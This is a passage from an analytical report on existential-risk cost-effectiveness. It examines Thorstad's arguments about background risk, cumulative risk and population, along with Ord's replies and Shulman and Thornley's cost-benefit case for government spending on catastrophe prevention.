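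Projects with better evidence can look much worse. NASA's Spaceguard Survey had spent $71 million by 2012 tracking large asteroids. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that every $100 spent lowered extinction risk by at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. If 10¹⁸ people are still to come, the cost is at most 20 cents per life. At a constant 20% risk, it rises to about $4 million per life (own arithmetic). The pessimist's remaining case for spending on safety therefore rests mainly on dangers like AI, where the possible reductions are largest but also hardest to estimate.

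### Bostrom's hundred million lives

Published estimates of the value of reducing risk are often far higher than the figure for constant 20% risk. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2024) attributes this to three errors: using the risk over the whole future instead of the risk per century, ignoring background risk, and neglecting how populations change. In a forum discussion of the working paper, Ord objected to the word "mistakes" because he thought Thorstad had only questioned other people's assumptions about risk and population, and had not found fault with the mathematics of morality.

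Thorstad's example of the first error comes from a 2013 paper by Bostrom, who imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Bostrom concluded that lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives.

This works only if the reduction is in *cumulative* risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe over all ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, a constant risk per century would have to be below about 1.8 in a million (my calculation; Thorstad gives 1.6). That is about 100,000 times lower than 20%, so a cut in cumulative risk that sounds tiny may require an enormous cut in the risk per century.

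If we instead lower only this century's risk by one millionth of a percentage point, and the risk is 20% in every later century, the benefit in Bostrom's scenario falls from a hundred million lives to about 50 (own arithmetic).

But risk may not be constant, as Dan Keys pointed out in a comment on Thorstad's blog version, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of lasting a billion years. Raising the 1% to 1.01% would then be enough to raise its overall chance of lasting a billion years by one in 100 million.

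Thorstad replied that adding one in 100 million to the chance of survival would be hard even if cumulative risk were already lower than he thinks. Whether it would be hard depends on how much lower the risk is. If humanity had a 10% chance of lasting a billion years and faced a 20% risk this century, lowering this century's risk by eight in 100 million would add that much (own arithmetic). Thorstad's better reply was that people who expect risk to decline have to argue that it will, because a model that assumes a decline isn't evidence for one.

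Ord made a similar objection in the forum discussion of Thorstad's paper. He argued that the action Bostrom is valuing only has to get humanity through the present danger, as long as there is some chance that later risk falls very low for other reasons. Ord pointed out that the nautilus, a shelled sea creature, belongs to a family that has survived for about 500 million years, so very low extinction rates do occur in nature. He thought even a one-in-a-million chance of risk falling that low would be enough for Bostrom's estimate to work.

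A one-in-a-million chance would reduce Bostrom's hundred million lives to about a hundred, unless the safe future might also be much larger than the one he describes. With a 10% chance, the benefit would be about ten million lives (own arithmetic). Ord said his own estimate was much higher than one in a million.

Thorstad and Ord agree that it is hard to keep risk low. Thorstad calls this a problem of coordination between generations, because a few reckless generations could undo the work of many careful ones. If the present generation runs a one-in-ten risk, 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million. Later generations would have to make sacrifices mainly for other people's benefit, and no generation can punish a later one for breaking the agreement. Ord praised this discussion and mentioned his proposal for a constitution for humanity,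 under which each generation could use only a share of a fixed total of existential risk.

### The price of preventing pandemics

Thorstad illustrates the second error with a 2017 paper in which Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimate the benefit of spending $250 billion on protection against biological threats. They assume that this would reduce the risk of an extinction-level biological catastrophe by 1%, and that such a catastrophe would destroy 10¹⁶ years of life, the total if Earth had a population of ten billion for the next million years.

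This calculation assumes that humanity is safe from everything else for a million years. Thorstad recalculates the cost with a total risk of 20% a century. The table shows his results for three ranges of biological risk, in dollars per year of life saved.

| Biological extinction risk per century | Published estimate | If the 1% cut lasts forever | If it lasts one century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | $0.13–5 | $50–200 | $250–1,000 |
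| 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 | $31–1,600 | $12,500–625,000 | $60,000–3.1 million |
| 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 7,000 | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 | $35,000–100,000 |

(By the published formula, the $5 in the first row should be $0.50.)

Thorstad estimates that the best global health work saves a year of life for about $100. Most of the published estimates are below this, but with a 20% background risk, nearly all the recalculated ones are above it. He presents the last column as correcting two errors, because he reads Millett and Snyder-Beattie as valuing a cut in risk in every century. But their formula counts only the catastrophes expected in one century, so the last column seems the fairer comparison. On that comparison, background risk raises the programme's cost per year of life about 2,000-fold (own arithmetic).

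Ord didn't see much difference between this and the first error. He agreed that if risk stays high, the benefit of reducing it falls from "overwhelming" to "just 'large'", but he thought it more contentious to assume that risk stays high than to assume that humanity will last as long as a typical species. A one-in-400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus would by itself give humanity an expected lifespan of a million years. Someone in the discussion asked why lasting high risk was the more contentious assumption, and considered that question the main point of disagreement.

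The nautilus calculation supports a long *average* future, but the value of the programme depends on futures in which the biological danger is real now and the other risks later disappear. Thorstad raises a related problem in a footnote. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate the level of risk and the size of the future separately and then multiply them, although riskier worlds tend to have shorter futures. Ord wished Thorstad had developed this point.

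### How many people there will be

Estimates of future population often assume that a region will hold as many people as it can support. William MacAskill, for example, uses one stick figure to represent ten billion future people. If humanity lasts 500 million years with ten billion people alive at a time, there would be five million figures. Thorstad instead uses Geruso and Spears's population projections, described earlier, which leave two or three.

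If $1 billion reduces existential risk by one in 100,000, the lower bound, then saving a future of 30 billion people costs about $3,300 per life, even with no background risk (own arithmetic). Low birth rates could therefore reduce the value of safety almost as much as a constant 20% risk does.

Thorstad also tests a far more optimistic assumption, Tarsney's model of space settlement at a tenth of the speed of light. He argues that settlers would normally move on only once their new planet had become crowded. If that took a thousand years and the next star were five light years away, settlement would spread at half a per cent of the speed of light. For Tarsney's million-dollar grant to beat the health grant, annual risk would then have to be below 0.00145%, compared with 0.0135% before. (At the old break-even rate, the health grant would now be worth over 4,000 times as much as the risk grant,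 by my arithmetic. Thorstad says 500 times.)

Ord defended the usual method as a simple, rough model. How many people a region can support may be a poor guide to how many will live there, but he thought it probably better than extending present trends for millions of years. He accepted that estimates should include the possibility of a permanent population collapse, but said this would hardly change the average. He suggested that Thorstad might do better to accept the averages and question whether we should act on them when they depend on unlikely, enormous futures.

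In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog replies that enormous futures still dominate even if Thorstad's points about risk and population each make survival a hundred times less valuable. But if Thorstad's assumptions are right, the loss is far more than a hundredfold. A constant 20% risk alone reduces one estimate for a civilisation spread across the Milky Way from 10³⁶ lives to 4 × 10²⁵, even if the galaxy is full from the start. The loss is limited to a hundredfold only for someone who gives lasting safety about a 1% chance, so this reply again depends on how likely we should think a large fall in risk is.

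### Counting only people now alive

We can avoid these disputes about the far future by counting only people alive today. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion of them, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth saves 160 million lives in expectation, while cutting a 2% risk by a tenth saves 16 million. Higher risk makes the same proportional cut more valuable here, as people originally expected, because the number of lives at stake doesn't depend on what happens in later centuries.

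At $5,000 a life, this report calculates that the larger cut would be worth up to $800 billion. This figure somewhat overstates the benefit, because most people now alive would already have died of other causes if the catastrophe came late in the century.

Spending $1 billion for a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe costs $12,500 per present life saved in expectation, which is worse than bed nets. For a pessimist who puts that chance at one in 1,000, the cost is $125, 40 times better than bed nets (own arithmetic). Pessimists may therefore have a strong case for safety that doesn't depend on models of later centuries. But this case includes at most eight billion lives, so it doesn't establish the astronomical value thesis.

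Counting only people now alive may also favour different projects. The forum post *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* considers nuclear war, which could kill billions but would usually leave survivors who could rebuild. The post assumes a 40% chance of nuclear war in the next hundred years, five billion deaths if it happens, and a cost of $25 billion to reduce the risk by 1%, which comes to $1,250 per life saved. Someone who counts only people now alive has little reason to treat extinction as special, because Parfit's war that kills everyone causes only slightly more deaths than his war that kills 99% of people.

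The $1,250 figure is probably too low, because the post combines the chance of *any* nuclear war with the deaths expected from a full-scale one. Ord's figure of 5% for a full-scale war would raise the cost to $10,000 (own arithmetic). The post also estimates the cost of reducing the risk using figures for work on biological threats, because its author knew of no numerical estimate for nuclear war.

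### A cost-benefit case for governments

In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley use standard cost-benefit analysis to argue that governments should do far more, even if future generations don't matter. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war, they put the risk at 17% or more over a century, or about 1.85% in a decade. This gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

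They propose a set of measures for the United States, including safer laboratories, prototype vaccines, early detection of new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. American agencies value a life by how much people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, of which about $510 billion goes to Americans already alive.

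This argument doesn't depend on any claim about the far future, and several of its assumptions are cautious. For example, it leaves out lives saved in other countries and smaller disasters that the same measures would prevent. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more reasonable.

The reduction in risk is the least certain number. The paper says it doesn't have room to defend the figure fully, and instead asks readers to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and consider whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. If the true reduction were below about 0.06 percentage points, the measures would cost more than they were worth on the same cautious assumptions (this report's calculation).

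Passing this test also doesn't make the programme one of the best ways to save lives. Reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves about five million people worldwide, at $80,000 each. Even a reduction of 0.5 points would cost $16,000 per life saved, more than three times GiveWell's figure for bed nets (own arithmetic). The United States already spends far more than that to save an American life, so the argument is a good reason to change how it spends its safety budget. A donor who cares equally about people everywhere would need to find the best measures in the programme, or count future people too.

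Shulman and Thornley recommend this approach to longtermists too, because they think the usual longtermist argument has unacceptable implications. If losing all future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, governments should impose extreme sacrifices on people today for tiny reductions in risk. Voters wouldn't accept higher taxes and cuts to medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, so no democratic government could keep such a policy.

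Shulman and Thornley also claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one, because the most effective measures pass a cost-benefit test and further measures reduce the risk by less and less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread this decade, and a 10% chance that it causes an existential catastrophe if it does. Halving either chance cuts the total risk from 1% to 0.5%, but then halving the other cuts it only to 0.25%. The main exception to their claim is refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. These do little for most people now alive, but Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments could fund them to the extent that present citizens are willing to pay for humanity's future.

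Whether "almost as much" is good enough depends on the value of the future. Suppose the longtermist policy would remove another 0.01 percentage points of risk. This extra reduction is worth five million lives if risk stays at 20%, but 10,000v if risk falls next century to one in 100 million (own arithmetic). A longtermist who expects risk to fall that far can still accept the compromise because the stronger policy is politically impossible, but can't call the difference small.

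### What Thorstad thinks follows

*High risk, low reward* ends with several implications, including one for longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill defend the claim that, in the most important decisions people face today, every option close to the best overall is close to the best for the far future and does much more good there than in the near future. Many longtermists support this claim by pointing to existential risk. Thorstad argues that if they are pessimists and reject the time of perils hypothesis, the value of reducing risk may be too small to support the claim.

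The constant-risk model supports this, whatever safety work costs. A fifth of the benefit of cutting a 20% risk comes this century, so the cut does only four times as much good in later centuries as in this one. That ratio is too small for the far future to dominate in the way Greaves and MacAskill have in mind.

Pessimism about existential risk also bears on how much morality demands of us. Critics of *consequentialism*, the view that we should do whatever has the best consequences, complain that it would require us to give away much of our money to help the poor. If the far future matters overwhelmingly, consequentialism might instead require us to neglect poverty and racial injustice for the sake of people who don't yet exist, which many find even harder to accept. Thorstad suggests that pessimism weakens this second objection, because it makes spending on the future less valuable and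 so may shift resources back to people alive today.

Consequentialists would still have to give a great deal, but more of it might go to people now alive. That shift is uncertain, because in the first row of the cost table AI safety work saves lives more cheaply than bed nets do. A pessimist who accepts that estimate should still give to safety work, even if risk never falls.

Thorstad also thinks pessimism gives opponents of longtermism a better reason for discounting the future. Some of them hold that benefits matter less simply because they come later, which many philosophers find hard to defend. A high existential risk justifies discounting later benefits without that assumption, because there may be nobody left to receive them.

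Over the short term, however, the two kinds of discounting differ. At a constant risk of 20% a century, a benefit a hundred years away keeps 80% of its value, compared with 14% at a discount rate of 2% a year. Constant risk takes much longer to make the future negligible, reducing a benefit 5,000 years away to about one 70,000th of its value. If risk instead falls to 0.01% a century after two centuries, that same benefit keeps 64% of its value (own arithmetic). Pessimism about risk therefore has the same effect as ordinary discounting only for benefits in the very distant future, and only if the risk stays high.

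*Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* adds that population may deserve more attention. If only 20 to 30 billion people are still to be born, increasing that number could matter more than protecting it, at least for people who think it good to create happy lives. Digital minds designed to value expansion might come closer than humans to filling the available space. Someone who wants the largest possible population might then put the safety of digital minds ahead of the welfare of future humans. Thorstad leaves readers to judge that conclusion.

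His last lesson is that if earlier estimates overlooked three important factors, present ones have probably overlooked others. This is a good reason to distrust any single estimate of the cost per life, but the true cost isn't necessarily higher, because an omitted factor can also make safety work look less valuable than it is. For example, if risk stays at 20% but the value of a century rises a millionfold after five centuries, the $2,000 per life in the first row of the cost table falls to about half a cent (own arithmetic).
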